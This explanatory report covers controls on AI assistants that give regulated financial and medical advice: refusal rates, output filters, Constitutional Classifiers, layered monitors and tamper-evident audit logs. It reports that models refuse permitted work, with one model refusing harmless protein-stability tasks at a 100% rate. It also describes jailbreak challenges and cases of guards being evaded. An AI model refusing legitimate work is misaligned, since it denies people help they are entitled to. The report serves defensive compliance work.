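| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 100.0 | 0.23 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 95.3 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 4.6 already refused all the riskiest prompts, so the stricter Opus 4.7 could not refuse any more of them, but it refused harmless work more than twice as often. However, the riskiest prompts still describe legitimate research, so some of the refusals that raise J may also be mistakes.

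Refusals also depended on the task. Across the four Claude models, the refusal rate for harmless prompts ranged from 10.1% for predicting a protein's structure to 100% for improving its stability. An overall rate would understate the refusals faced by a laboratory that mostly does stability work.

Nearly all of the Claude refusals cited the same safety policy, so Weidener and colleagues think a filter may have produced them. Their figures therefore describe the whole service, not the model alone.

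That may help explain why developers' own numbers look so different. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model refused none of a set of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and that Fable 5 refused 0.01%. Yet *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of requests those safeguards blocked by about 85% to reduce false positives. A bank can make the same mistake by testing the model without the filter that will run alongside it.

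Models now answer most health questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% overall and 2.0% in Zulu, while GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

In Anthropic's results on self-harm, adding the system prompt of its own chat product raised Fable 5.1's refusal rate on harmless questions from zero to 0.45%. It also raised the share of long, risky conversations that the model handled appropriately from 60% to 94%. For a clinic, that improvement would be worth the small rise in false refusals.

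### What counts as a refusal

HealMed counted a response as a refusal only if the model openly declined and gave no substantive information. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of safety training, told its human labellers to use a wider definition, which also includes answers that seem helpful but withhold the core of what the user asked for. If a customer asks what Fund X charges and gets two friendly paragraphs on why charges matter, that is a refusal only under the wider definition.

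Counting partial answers as refusals can change the result a great deal. Weidener and colleagues used a five-level scale from full compliance to no usable response. Averaged over their models, 20% of responses to harmless prompts were refusals, or 38% with partial answers included. The bank should count partial answers separately, because "I can't recommend a fund, but here are the charges" is the reply it wants to the €20,000 question.

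A firm that can read its model's probabilities can also measure how close the model comes to refusing. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities of a fixed set *S* of refusal phrases:

*P*(refusal | *x*) = Σ *P*(*y* | *x*), over every phrase *y* in *S*

This can detect a drift towards refusal before customers notice it. But the set includes "No,", which could also begin a good answer to "Is there a charge for closing my account?", so the bank would need its own list.

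### A test set from the bank's own traffic

False refusals are easier to find than missed violations because they are all among the answers the filter blocked or the questions the model declined. But the bank has to keep the blocked answers, not just the stock messages that replaced them.

Reviewers can then read a random sample. If they check 300 of the day's 1,158 blocked answers and find 258 lawful, the share of wrong blocks is 86%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 90%, or roughly 950 to 1,040 wrong blocks a day. For the model's own refusals, software can search for short answers and typical phrases, and reviewers can check a sample of the results. They should also read some of the remaining answers, since the search will miss refusals written as friendly paragraphs about charges.

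The bank also needs a fixed set of test questions to run on every new version of the model or filter. Most should be a random sample of real, permitted questions, with personal details removed. A separate part should contain questions near the boundary, such as comparisons of two funds, with its score reported separately so that it doesn't distort the overall rate. Questions from branch counters and call centres are worth adding because customers who have learned that the assistant won't discuss funds stop asking it about them.

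The size of the test set also matters here. If the system refuses none of 1,000 permitted questions, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which is about 300 false refusals a day at 100,000 permitted questions a day.

### What the remedies cost

**A clearer rule.** The cheapest remedy to try is telling the filter what it should pass as well as what it should block. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) tested an allowlist, a blocklist and both together on 2,000 messages, about half of which the guard should have blocked:

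| Configuration | Missed, of 996 | Wrongly blocked, of 1,004 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 249 | 37 |
| Allowlist | 99 | 37 |
| Revised allowlist | 47 | 36 |
| Blocklist | 488 | 87 |
| Allowlist and blocklist | 20 | 82 |

The revised allowlist removed four-fifths of the misses without adding any wrong blocks. At the bank's rate of 200 violations in 100,000 answers, combining it with a blocklist would catch about five more violations and wrongly block about 4,600 more answers a day. The combination looks acceptable in the test, where it caught 27 more messages and wrongly blocked 46 more, because half of the test messages are violations.

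**Matched permitted examples.** A guard or an assistant trained on the lawful halves of matched pairs may learn to pass the violations too, so the bank should always test both halves and compare versions at more than one threshold. In *AgentPolicyForge*, a later version of the guard let fewer violations succeed at level 4 (10.84%, down from 19.63%) but wrongly stopped more harmless tasks (6.73%, up from 3.55%), so much of the apparent gain could have come from a stricter threshold. But from level 2 upwards, the later version did slightly better on both measures.

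Replacing refusals with partial answers, as safe completions do, helps the customer but also makes the model write more text close to what is prohibited, any of which could imply a recommendation. In tests by Weidener and colleagues, nine of 18 leading models often gave hedged but substantial help with the riskiest prompts, which a count of refusals alone would not detect.

**Thresholds by category.** Some filters, including PGuard, let a firm set a separate threshold for each kind of violation. Suppose advice to hold a fund accounts for 300 of the bank's 998 wrong blocks and only ten of its 160 correct ones. If the bank stopped blocking that category, it would let through 30 acceptable answers for each violation it missed, compared with 17 if it raised the threshold everywhere. But it would also miss ten violations that it could have caught, so it is better to send that category to a judge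 or a person. Anthropic's change to its biology safeguards was also selective. According to Constantin, it kept the block on work such as virology and toxicology. An 85% cut in blocks may not mean an 85% cut in false refusals, because some of the removed blocks may have been correct.

**Regeneration.** Asking the model for another answer also helps customers whose permitted question led to a real violation, if the second answer omits the recommendation. With one retry and independent errors, the 998 wrong blocks would fall to about ten. But the second answer will often resemble the first and trigger the filter again. If the model repeats its recommendation in all 160 correctly blocked cases, the filter passes 32 of them on the retry, and missed violations rise from 40 to 72.

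**Handover to a person.** If staff spent three minutes reviewing each flag, the filter's 1,158 daily flags would take about 58 hours a day, and the 411 left after a second check would take about 21. If reviewers wrongly approved 5% of the 152 violations among those 411, about eight more would reach customers each day. A bank can tell the customer that an adviser will reply tomorrow, but a clinic can't delay its answer to a question about chest pain, so it needs an approved emergency message that the filter never blocks.

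## Comparing filters and training on the same questions

The fairest way to compare a filter with training is to send the same questions to the model alone and to the model with a filter. Few studies do this, and most of them concern dangerous content, not regulated advice.

### High-risk medical questions

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, introduced MedHarm, a set of 1,100 medical questions in ten categories of serious harm, such as deliberate overdose and dangerous drug interactions. They tested 15 models without any guard. A judge model counted an answer as unsafe if it contained any unsafe medical content, even if hedged, and it agreed with human labels on 91% of a sample of 200. These are some of the results:

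| Model | Unsafe answers, % |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 8.7 |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B, a medical model | 23.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, a medical model | 61.2 |

Newer or larger models were not always safer. GPT-5.5 gave more unsafe answers than GPT-5.3, and more than a Llama model small enough for a clinic to run on one graphics card. Most of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's unsafe answers (13 of 18) were in one category, on illegal organ removal and anaesthesia.

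Whether medical fine-tuning made UltraMedical less safe depends on which version of Llama 3.1 8B its developers started from. Meta released a base model without safety training and an Instruct version with it. The base model gave 59.7% unsafe answers, close to UltraMedical's 61.2%. If the developers started from Instruct, they removed nearly all of its safety training, but if they started from the base model, there was little to remove.

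Tsinghua C3I Lab probably trained *Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical* from the Instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B rather than the base model. Li and colleagues list Instruct as the starting point, as do the metadata the lab published with the model. But the lab's page for the model mentions only "Meta's Llama-3.1-8B", and *UltraMedical* (2024) describes how the same project trained earlier versions from base models.

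Either way, medical fine-tuning need not do this much damage. The model with "Medical-Finetuned" in its name started from Instruct, and its rate of unsafe answers was only 4.8%. Aloe-Beta started from the base model and had less than half the base model's rate, which Li and colleagues attribute to safety examples in its training data. A clinic can't tell how safe a model is from the word "medical" in its name, so it has to test the exact version it will run.

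### The same questions with a guard in front

Li and colleagues then added guards to five models. The guards screened only the questions, so this experiment doesn't show how well they would catch a bad answer. These are the percentages of questions that still got an unsafe answer:

| Model | No guard | Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | ShieldGemma, 2 billion | OpenAI's moderation service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
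| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Med-V1-L3B | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 18.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 22.9 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 61.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 34.0 |

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma almost eliminated unsafe answers, even from OpenBioLLM. But every question in the set was high-risk, so a guard that blocked everything would have let no unsafe answers through. The researchers measured false alarms on 1,000 questions from a set based on the US medical licensing exam, but the paper gives two different sets of results. Llama Guard wrongly blocked 7.4% or 6.4% of these questions, and ShieldGemma 5.3% or 1.3%.

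Whether Llama Guard's wrong blocks are worth accepting depends on the model it filters. Suppose a clinic's assistant gets 100,000 questions, of which 1,000 are as risky as MedHarm's. Llama Guard would wrongly block at least 6,300 of the others. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it would prevent about 15 unsafe answers, with more than 400 wrong blocks for each one prevented. With OpenBioLLM, it would prevent about 617, with 10 to 12 wrong blocks for each. A clinic using OpenBioLLM would do better to switch to another model.

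OpenAI's moderation service shows how a filter and a model can fail on the same questions. It blocked 46% of the questions, so if its misses were unrelated to the models' failures, it should have prevented about 46% of each model's unsafe answers. It prevented close to that share for the two least safe models, OpenBioLLM (45%) and Mistral (41%), but only about 10% for Qwen and Med-V1, and none of the 18 unsafe answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probably both the service and the better-trained models handled the openly harmful questions correctly and failed more often on those that sounded like ordinary clinical work.

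Llama Guard's misses did not overlap with the models' failures in this way. The filter let through 15 questions, but even OpenBioLLM answered only one of them unsafely. So a firm has to measure the overlap for each pair of filter and model.

### Why a guard can make refusals worse

The researchers also scored "safe helpfulness", meaning whether an answer avoided harmful detail and still gave sensible clinical guidance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 96.2 out of 100 by itself and 1.3 with Llama Guard screening the questions first. The model already refused nearly all of these questions well, for example by suggesting safe alternatives. Llama Guard blocked the questions before the model could answer, so the user got a fixed refusal, which scored zero.

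OpenAI's service blocked just under half of the questions, and the score fell by about the same proportion, to 50.8. The stock message therefore accounts for almost all of the loss. A clinic could recover some of it by writing a better message, with an emergency number and advice on whom to call. But one message can't suit both a person who has taken too many tablets and a nurse checking a maximum dose, whereas a well-trained model can respond to each.

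An output filter avoids most of this problem, because the model answers first and the filter can let a good refusal through. At a bank, a filter on questions would replace the reply "I can't recommend a fund, but here are the charges" with a stock message, while an output filter should allow it.

### How many bad answers an output filter catches

*How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* (2025) tested output filters separately. It comes from Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products and so benefits if built-in filters look inadequate. In early 2025, Unit 42 compared three unnamed cloud platforms, with the same underlying model and every filter at its strictest setting, using 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 malicious ones that had worked in earlier attacks.

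The model refused 109 of the 123 malicious prompts without help. These are the results for the other 14, with the input filters turned off:

| Platform | Caught by the output filter | Reached the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 13 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 |

Training stopped 89% of the attacks, and the filters stopped 57% to 93% of the rest. The 14 remaining answers are too few to rank the platforms. The 95% confidence interval for Platform 1's recall runs from about 39% to 84%, and the intervals for all three platforms overlap. Another table in the article gives much lower counts of blocked answers (two, one and none), and the article doesn't fully reconcile the two sets of figures.

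The input filters differed more clearly. Platform 3 blocked 92% of the malicious prompts but also 13.1% of the harmless ones, including 95 mathematics questions. Platform 2 blocked almost as many malicious prompts (91%) but only 0.6% of the harmless ones. The output filters wrongly blocked at most two harmless answers on any platform. Unit 42 attributes this to the model, whose answers to harmless prompts contained little that would trigger the filters. This is unlikely to hold for a bank, because its permitted answers about Fund X look much more like violations.

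*COMPASS* (2026) reports a worse result for filters. In tests of AI agents that search for information, filters on queries and retrieved documents reduced harmful output only slightly and made the system up to 11.6 times slower. A training method performed better on both counts. However, the researchers developed that method themselves, and neither kind of filter checked the final answer.

### Constitutional Classifiers

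Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a larger test of filters on top of a trained model. Anthropic wrote a list of permitted kinds of content, such as recipes for mustard, and prohibited kinds, such as recipes for mustard gas. It used Claude to generate many synthetic questions and answers from the list, then trained an input filter and an output filter on them.

On 10,000 synthetic prompts designed to defeat safeguards, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 86% without the filters and 4.4% with them. The filters therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that got past the model's training. Training itself stopped only 14% of all the attacks, compared with 89% in Unit 42's test. Much of the difference comes from the prompts, because Anthropic included many of the attacks that worked best against current models. None of these percentages is a general measure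 of how much training or filtering contributes.

The filters increased computing costs by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. In a week-long public challenge in February 2025, 339 people who got past at least one of the eight target questions spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to break the system, and four of them got detailed answers to all eight.

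### A cheap check before a costly one

In the 2026 version, a filter assesses the answer together with the question (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). Attackers had found answers that looked harmless on their own but were harmful in context.

To keep costs down, the system works in two stages:

1. **A probe checks every exchange.** It takes a weighted sum of numbers that the assistant's model computes anyway as it writes, so it costs almost nothing to run.
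2. **A separate guard model checks the suspicious ones.** The system sends it any exchange whose probe score exceeds a threshold. It then combines the two scores and refuses if the result is too high.

The combined score is

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(guard)

where each *z* is the log-odds that the exchange is harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which records a filter's decisions without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the guard model, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, or about one in 110 of the exchanges sent to the guard model.

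Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, calls this an 87% drop from the original system. That figure compares 0.05% with the 0.38-point increase in the 2025 study, which came from a different model and a small sample. The paper has a better baseline, because the researchers also measured their own implementation of the older design:

| System | Refused, % of real traffic | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found |
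|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 0.073 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One guard, question and answer together | 0.038 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small guard, then larger guard | 0.036 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then guard | 0.050 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 |

The drop from 0.073% to 0.05% is about 32%. Two of the intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one. The summary also describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless questions, but the paper defines it as a share of all traffic, so some of the refusals may have been correct.

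The clearest gain is the lower cost. The gain in security is less certain than it looks in the table, because one weakness in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate as high as 28 per million, which is above the older design's rate of 19 per million. Still, the final system was hard to break. Testers spent an estimated 1,700 hours on it, and none found a method that worked on all eight target questions.

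### What carries over to regulated advice

Anthropic says the method can be adapted to any topic, but both studies tested it on content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A bank could reuse much of the design. It could generate training examples from a written list of permitted and prohibited answers, and it should give its filter both the question and the answer.

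The bank would usually need an open-weight model to build the probe. If it rents a model, a small guard model could make the first check instead.

The error rates will not carry over to the bank. Very few people ask a general chatbot about nerve agents, so a first check can dismiss almost everything by subject. Many of the bank's customers ask about investments, and the lawful answers mention the same funds as the unlawful ones. The first check might therefore send 30% or 40% of answers to the second check, rather than 5.5%, which would remove much of the saving.

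The bank also needs a stricter definition of failure than Anthropic's. Its researchers counted a serious weakness only if testers got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. A bank is in breach after one prohibited sentence to one customer, who may have asked in good faith.

### A filter in live commercial use

*Persona Guardrail* describes a filter that Uber uses with its customer-facing assistants. Uber reports that in live use the filter blocks less than 1% of legitimate messages and allows less than 2% of those it should stop. The figures are encouraging, but Uber doesn't give the number of messages behind them or results for each assistant.

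The filter uses a general model with a written description of each assistant's job. The revised allowlist that did well in the benchmark caught 93.5% of messages outside the assistant's job but not malicious, while the blocklist caught only 14.5%. A bank could therefore describe the answers it allows, such as charges, risk ratings and full product lists, and treat anything else as doubtful.

This would help less with implied recommendations, which can look like ordinary product information. The benchmark's banking assistant doesn't test that problem, because its prohibited actions were things like making unauthorised transfers and disclosing passwords. The filter also blocked 6.4% of that assistant's legitimate messages, the highest rate of the four assistants tested. Uber didn't report how often its assistants would have stayed within their limits without the filter, so the figures don't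 show how much the filter adds.

### When both controls fail on the same cases

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that layers of protection multiply their benefits only if they fail independently. For the bank's two controls, the relevant formula is

*P*(violation reaches customer) = *P*(model violates) × *P*(filter misses | model violates)

If the model violates the rule on 2% of risky questions and the filter misses 20% of those violations, 0.4% of risky questions lead to a breach. The filter's miss rate must be measured on violations that this model writes.

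Suppose 10,000 risky questions produce 200 violations, and the filter is much better at catching open recommendations than implied ones. The numbers are invented.

| | Written by the model | Missed by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Open recommendations | 150 | 10 |
| Implied recommendations | 50 | 30 |
| Total | 200 | 40 |

Here the filter misses 20% of all violations but 60% of the implied recommendations. If the bank switched to a model that also violated the rule 2% of the time, but only by implication, the same filter would let through 120 violations. The breach rate would triple to 1.2%, even though the model's violation rate and the filter's published recall had not changed.

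The mix also limits what further training can achieve. If training removed all 150 open recommendations, the model's violation rate would fall from 2% to 0.5%. But the rate of violations reaching customers would fall only from 0.4% to 0.3%, because the filter was already catching most of the open recommendations.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured such overlaps for checks on software agents' actions. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. A layer of 174 text patterns missed 13.4% of them, and a judge model missed 10.5%. Both missed 1.3% of the actions, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Two judge models each missed 10.5%, and 5.2% of the actions got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent.

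Yang converts these results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

*n* = ln(share that every layer missed) / ln(*g*)

where *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. The patterns and the judge come to about 2.1 layers, and the two judges to about 1.3. A second judge was therefore worth about a third of what the simple multiplication promises.

The advantage of mixing patterns with a judge may be smaller elsewhere, partly because the runtime's developers had revised the patterns in response to some of the test cases. On a separate set of cases, the patterns missed 52.9% of the actions they should have blocked, and their errors overlapped more with the judges'. Also, nobody in the study was trying to evade the checks.

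Some cases are hard for any check, so the overlap between judges also doesn't prove that they share a flaw. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the overlap to difficulty, depending on the method. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that safeguards around one model did not fail independently, and that much of the overlap came from how hard each case was.

An extra set of patterns reduced the pattern layer's own misses by 20%, but it caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A filter's accuracy by itself is therefore a poor guide to how much it would add to existing controls. A bank choosing a second filter should collect the violations that get past its current controls and count how many each candidate catches.

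A second check is more likely to catch what the first misses if the two use different information. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their probe and a separate guard were more independent than those of two separate guards. But matching text patterns would still not help catch implied recommendations, however independent its errors were.

A firm can also train the model to work with its filter. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) used a guard's verdicts as part of the reward, to steer the model away from borderline answers. When the guard's verdict was the only reward, the smallest model learned to refuse almost everything. This training also penalises only the violations that the guard catches, so the violations that remain are likely to be ones it misses. Compliance officers, or at least a different judge model, should check the result.

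### Which control suits which prohibition

The first step is to find the prohibitions that ordinary code can enforce. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules in three benchmarks for specialised AI agents, one of them medical. It found that exact checks could enforce 74% of the rules, and 95% of those needed only simple code. One example is a rule that an airline's agent must not cancel a flight that has already flown.

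When the rules were only in the prompt, agents broke the enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. Exact checks prevented those violations, and the agents completed as many tasks as before or more. A better model reduced violations but was not a substitute for the checks. On one benchmark, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%.

These rules mostly govern actions, and code can do far less about what an assistant says. The following allocation is a judgement from the evidence so far:

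| Prohibition | Main control | Second control |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeding a payment or risk limit | Ordinary code | Staff approval for exceptions |
| Leaving out a required warning | Code that adds the text | Regular review of the wording |
| Revealing another customer's details | Code that restricts access to the data | Output filter |
| Openly recommending a fund | Output filter with the firm's written rule | System prompt and training |
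| Implying that a fund is suitable | Training and system prompt | Judge that receives the question and the answer |
| Giving advice gradually over a conversation | Limits on what the assistant may ask | Judge that receives the whole conversation |
| Giving a diagnosis | Training to give safe, partial answers | Output filter with an approved emergency message |

A filter is the better main control when violations are fairly easy to recognise, or when the rule depends on the firm's permissions and may change, provided tests show the filter isn't rule-blind.

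Training matters more when lawful and unlawful answers are very similar, or when a refusal could hurt someone, because it makes a good answer more likely, while a filter can only reject a poor one. The table therefore puts training first for implied recommendations and diagnoses, although no study here tested either control on implied investment advice in real customer conversations.

If the bank's tests show that 0.4% of risky questions still lead to a breach, and its lawyers consider that too many, a third filter may add little. The bank would probably do better to narrow the assistant's job. An input check could recognise questions like "What should I do with €20,000?" and return general information that the lawyers have approved instead of an answer written by the model.

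## Keeping audit records and maintaining the controls

Suppose a customer complains in June about something the bank's assistant told them in February. The bank may have changed the rule, the filter and the model since then, so an auditor can only work out what happened if the bank stored enough information at the time. An ordinary chat history isn't enough, because it shows the text the customer received but not how the filter treated it.

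### One log entry

A category log is a record of each filter decision that names the prohibition involved. This is an invented entry for the €20,000 question:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and place | 9 February 2026, 14:02:11, conversation 7f3a, first turn |
| Question | "I have €20,000 that I won't need for ten years. What should I do with it?" |
| Answer from the model | "People in your position usually do well with Fund X." |
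| Category | Implied recommendation |
| Score and threshold | 0.81, with a flag at 0.70 or above |
| Rule | Version 12, in force since 5 January |
| Filter | Version 3.2 |
| Model and system prompt | Supplier's exact model identifier, prompt version 31 |
| Action | Blocked and replaced with approved message 4 |
| Answer the customer received | "I can't recommend a product, but here are the charges and risk rating of each fund." |
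| Human review | Compliance officer B, 11 February: block correct |

An auditor can use the score and the threshold to work out what the filter would have done at a different threshold. The version numbers are useful only if the bank also keeps what they refer to, especially the full text of rule 12 as the filter received it. When advice builds up over a conversation, the auditor also needs the earlier messages.

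The bank should log every answer, including those that pass the filter. A log of only blocked answers would omit the ones customers read. If the filter times out, the entry should record a timeout rather than a pass. If the assistant makes three attempts at an answer, the bank should log each one separately.

### What the log can prove

With these fields, an auditor can confirm that the filter ran and see which rule it received, what it returned and what the customer got. If the bank has kept version 3.2 of the filter, the auditor can run the stored answer through it again and compare the scores.

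The log can't prove that the verdict was right. A filter can name the correct clause without having applied it, as the tests for rule blindness showed. A pass is even weaker evidence, since it means only that the score was below 0.70. Only the human review field helps establish whether the bank's decision was correct, and most entries won't have a review.

The bank also cannot tell from a log alone whether any entries are missing. The bank can check by comparing the number of entries with an independent count, such as the number of model calls on the supplier's bill.

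Showing that nobody has altered the entries takes some cryptography. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, built a system that does this for AI agents under test by a regulator. A planning model turns the user's request into a list of expected actions and applicable regulations. A monitor then compares each action with the list, blocks it if it doesn't match, and records the action and the verdict. Each record *i* gets a code

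*c*ᵢ = H(*c*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *i* ‖ *m*ᵢ)

where *m*ᵢ is a hash of the record's content, H is the hash function and ‖ means that the items are joined together. A hash is a short code that changes completely if any part of the input changes. Because each code depends on the one before it, anyone who edits, deletes or reorders a record changes the last code in the chain.

That isn't enough if the firm controls the log, because the firm could change a record and recalculate every later code. KNOX therefore runs the agent and the monitor inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that even the computer's owner can't tamper with. It signs the last code with a key that the chip maker vouches for. A bank could get part of the benefit more cheaply by sending the latest code to its auditor every evening. After that, the bank couldn't change the day's entries unnoticed, but they could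 have been false from the start.

The extra work in KNOX took less than 1% of the time the models needed. This figure excludes the judge model's own computing time and the overhead of running models in protected hardware, which was below 7% in earlier benchmarks.

In the tests, the checks that used exact comparison made no mistakes, but the judge model that decided whether disclosures of personal data complied with European or American privacy law made some. It blocked every unlawful disclosure by agents running on two of three models but only 81.8% of those by agents running on the third, and it allowed 90% to 96% of the lawful ones. The signed record would show an auditor what the judge decided in each case, including the cases it got wrong. Duddu and colleagues suggest that regulators use their own examples to test the judge separately. They describe how KNOX could record ordinary chatbot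 sessions, but they tested it only on agents.

### Evidence about a trained-in constraint

With a trained-in constraint, the log contains only the model's answer or refusal, with no separate verdict. If the model had refused the €20,000 customer, the log would show the refusal but not its cause, which might be the bank's rule, the developer's general caution or a misreading of the question.

The bank should store the model's written reasoning if the supplier provides it, because it may help a reviewer see when the model misunderstood the customer. But the reasoning may be incomplete, so it isn't a record of the decision.

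Dated test results are better evidence. If the auditor asks whether the bank had good reason to use its February model, the bank can produce that version's results on a fixed set of questions. The results show how that version generally behaves, but they can't establish why it gave one particular answer.

To investigate a single incident, the bank can replay the conversation by sending the same messages to the same model version, say, 100 times, with the same system prompt and temperature. If 30 of the answers recommend a fund, the fault is systematic and other customers have probably encountered it. If none do, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, which would mean many breaches if the question is popular. The bank should run replays soon after a complaint, because they work only while the supplier still offers that version.

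A bank that relies mainly on trained-in constraints can also attach a filter that records its results but blocks nothing. The filter adds no false refusals and, if it runs after the customer receives the answer, no delay. It gives the bank a category log it would otherwise lack, though this log has the same limits as any other category log.

### Estimating how many answers break the rule

Duddu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require an agent's share of blocked actions to stay below some limit before a firm may deploy it. But a low share could mean either that the agent rarely breaks the rule or that the filter misses most violations.

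If *v* is the true violation rate, the filter flags

flagged share = recall × *v* + false positive rate × (1 − *v*)

Solving for *v* gives

*v* = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

At the bank with 100,000 answers a day, the filter flags 1.158% of them. With 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate, *v* is 0.158 / 79, or 0.2%. The trouble is that nearly all the flags are false positives, so a tiny error in the false positive rate changes the result enormously:

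| Assumed false positive rate | Estimated violation rate | Violations a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.33% | 326 |
| 1.0% | 0.20% | 200 |
| 1.1% | 0.07% | 74 |
| 1.158% | 0% | 0 |
| 1.2% | −0.05% | Impossible |

The bank is unlikely to know its false positive rate this precisely. If it tested the filter on 5,000 permitted answers and the filter flagged 50, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.76% to 1.32%. The estimated number of violations could then be anywhere from zero to about 500 a day. To know the false positive rate to within 0.02 percentage points, the bank would have to label about 950,000 permitted answers.

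Errors in recall do less damage here. If recall were 67% or 89% instead of 80%, the estimate would be 0.24% or 0.18%.

A better method is to review a sample of the flagged answers, which doesn't require knowing the false positive rate. If reviewers read 300 of the day's 1,158 flagged answers and find 42 real violations, the filter caught about 162 that day. Dividing by the filter's 80% recall gives about 203 violations in total. Counting only sampling error, the range is roughly 150 to 270, much narrower than the earlier range.

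Both methods still depend on recall, which can fall when the model changes. Suppose that after an update, all 200 daily violations were implied recommendations, of which the filter catches 40%. The filter would miss 120 violations a day instead of 40, but daily flags would fall from 1,158 to 1,078, which would look like an improvement on the compliance dashboard.

### Reading the answers that nobody flagged

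The only way to find out what the filter misses is to have people read answers that it passed. This is dull work because nearly all of those answers are fine. At 80% recall, the filter misses 40 violations a day among 98,842 unflagged answers, or about one in 2,500.

Suppose reviewers read a random 3,000 unflagged answers and find no violations. This is good news, but not as good as it sounds. With 95% confidence, the true rate among unflagged answers is below about 0.1%, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one violation:

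1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.1%

A rate of 0.1% would still mean about 99 missed violations a day. If the bank's filter misses 40 a day, a sample of 3,000 answers has about a 30% chance of containing none of them. To bring the limit down to 0.01%, or about ten a day, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 answers without finding a violation. At half a minute each, that would take 250 hours. These limits assume that the reviewers recognise every violation. If they notice only 80% of them, the limit for 3,000 answers rises from 0.1% to about 0.125%.

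The bank can learn far more from the same effort by sampling where violations are likely. Suppose all 40 missed violations are among about 8,140 unflagged answers that mention investments. A random sample of 3,000 of those would contain about 15, enough to estimate the total missed and see what they have in common. Scaled up to all 8,140 answers, that gives about 41 missed violations a day. With 162 caught, the filter's estimated recall is 162 / 203, or 80%, based on live answers rather than test examples.

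Reviewers should also read some answers on other subjects, or the bank won't find out if its assistant recommends Fund X to people who ask about travel insurance. When the bank combines results from the groups, it has to weight each group's violation rate by the group's size. Complaints can reveal more violations but can't replace the sample, because customers who are happy with the advice won't complain about it.

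### What the law requires firms to keep

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Under Articles 19 and 26, the developer and the firm that uses the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep them as part of the records that financial law already requires. The Act leaves most of the logs' contents unspecified and lists minimum fields only for certain biometric systems.

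These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

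The bank's assistant probably isn't covered even then. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, which include assessing a person's creditworthiness but not explaining savings accounts and funds. If the bank later let the assistant judge who qualifies for a loan, it would probably be covered. A clinic has to check whether its assistant counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment, since that could bring it under the rules for products.

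The bank's more pressing duty comes from MiFID II, which already requires investment firms to keep records of their services and of communications intended to lead to client orders, generally for five years.

American rules would apply if the bank had a US broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for customers or itself. Rule 17a-4(b)(4) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers to keep, for at least three years, the communications they receive and send "relating to its business as such". Neither the SEC nor the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's own regulator, has settled how the rule applies to AI prompts and responses in general. Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026) described the question as undecided in July.

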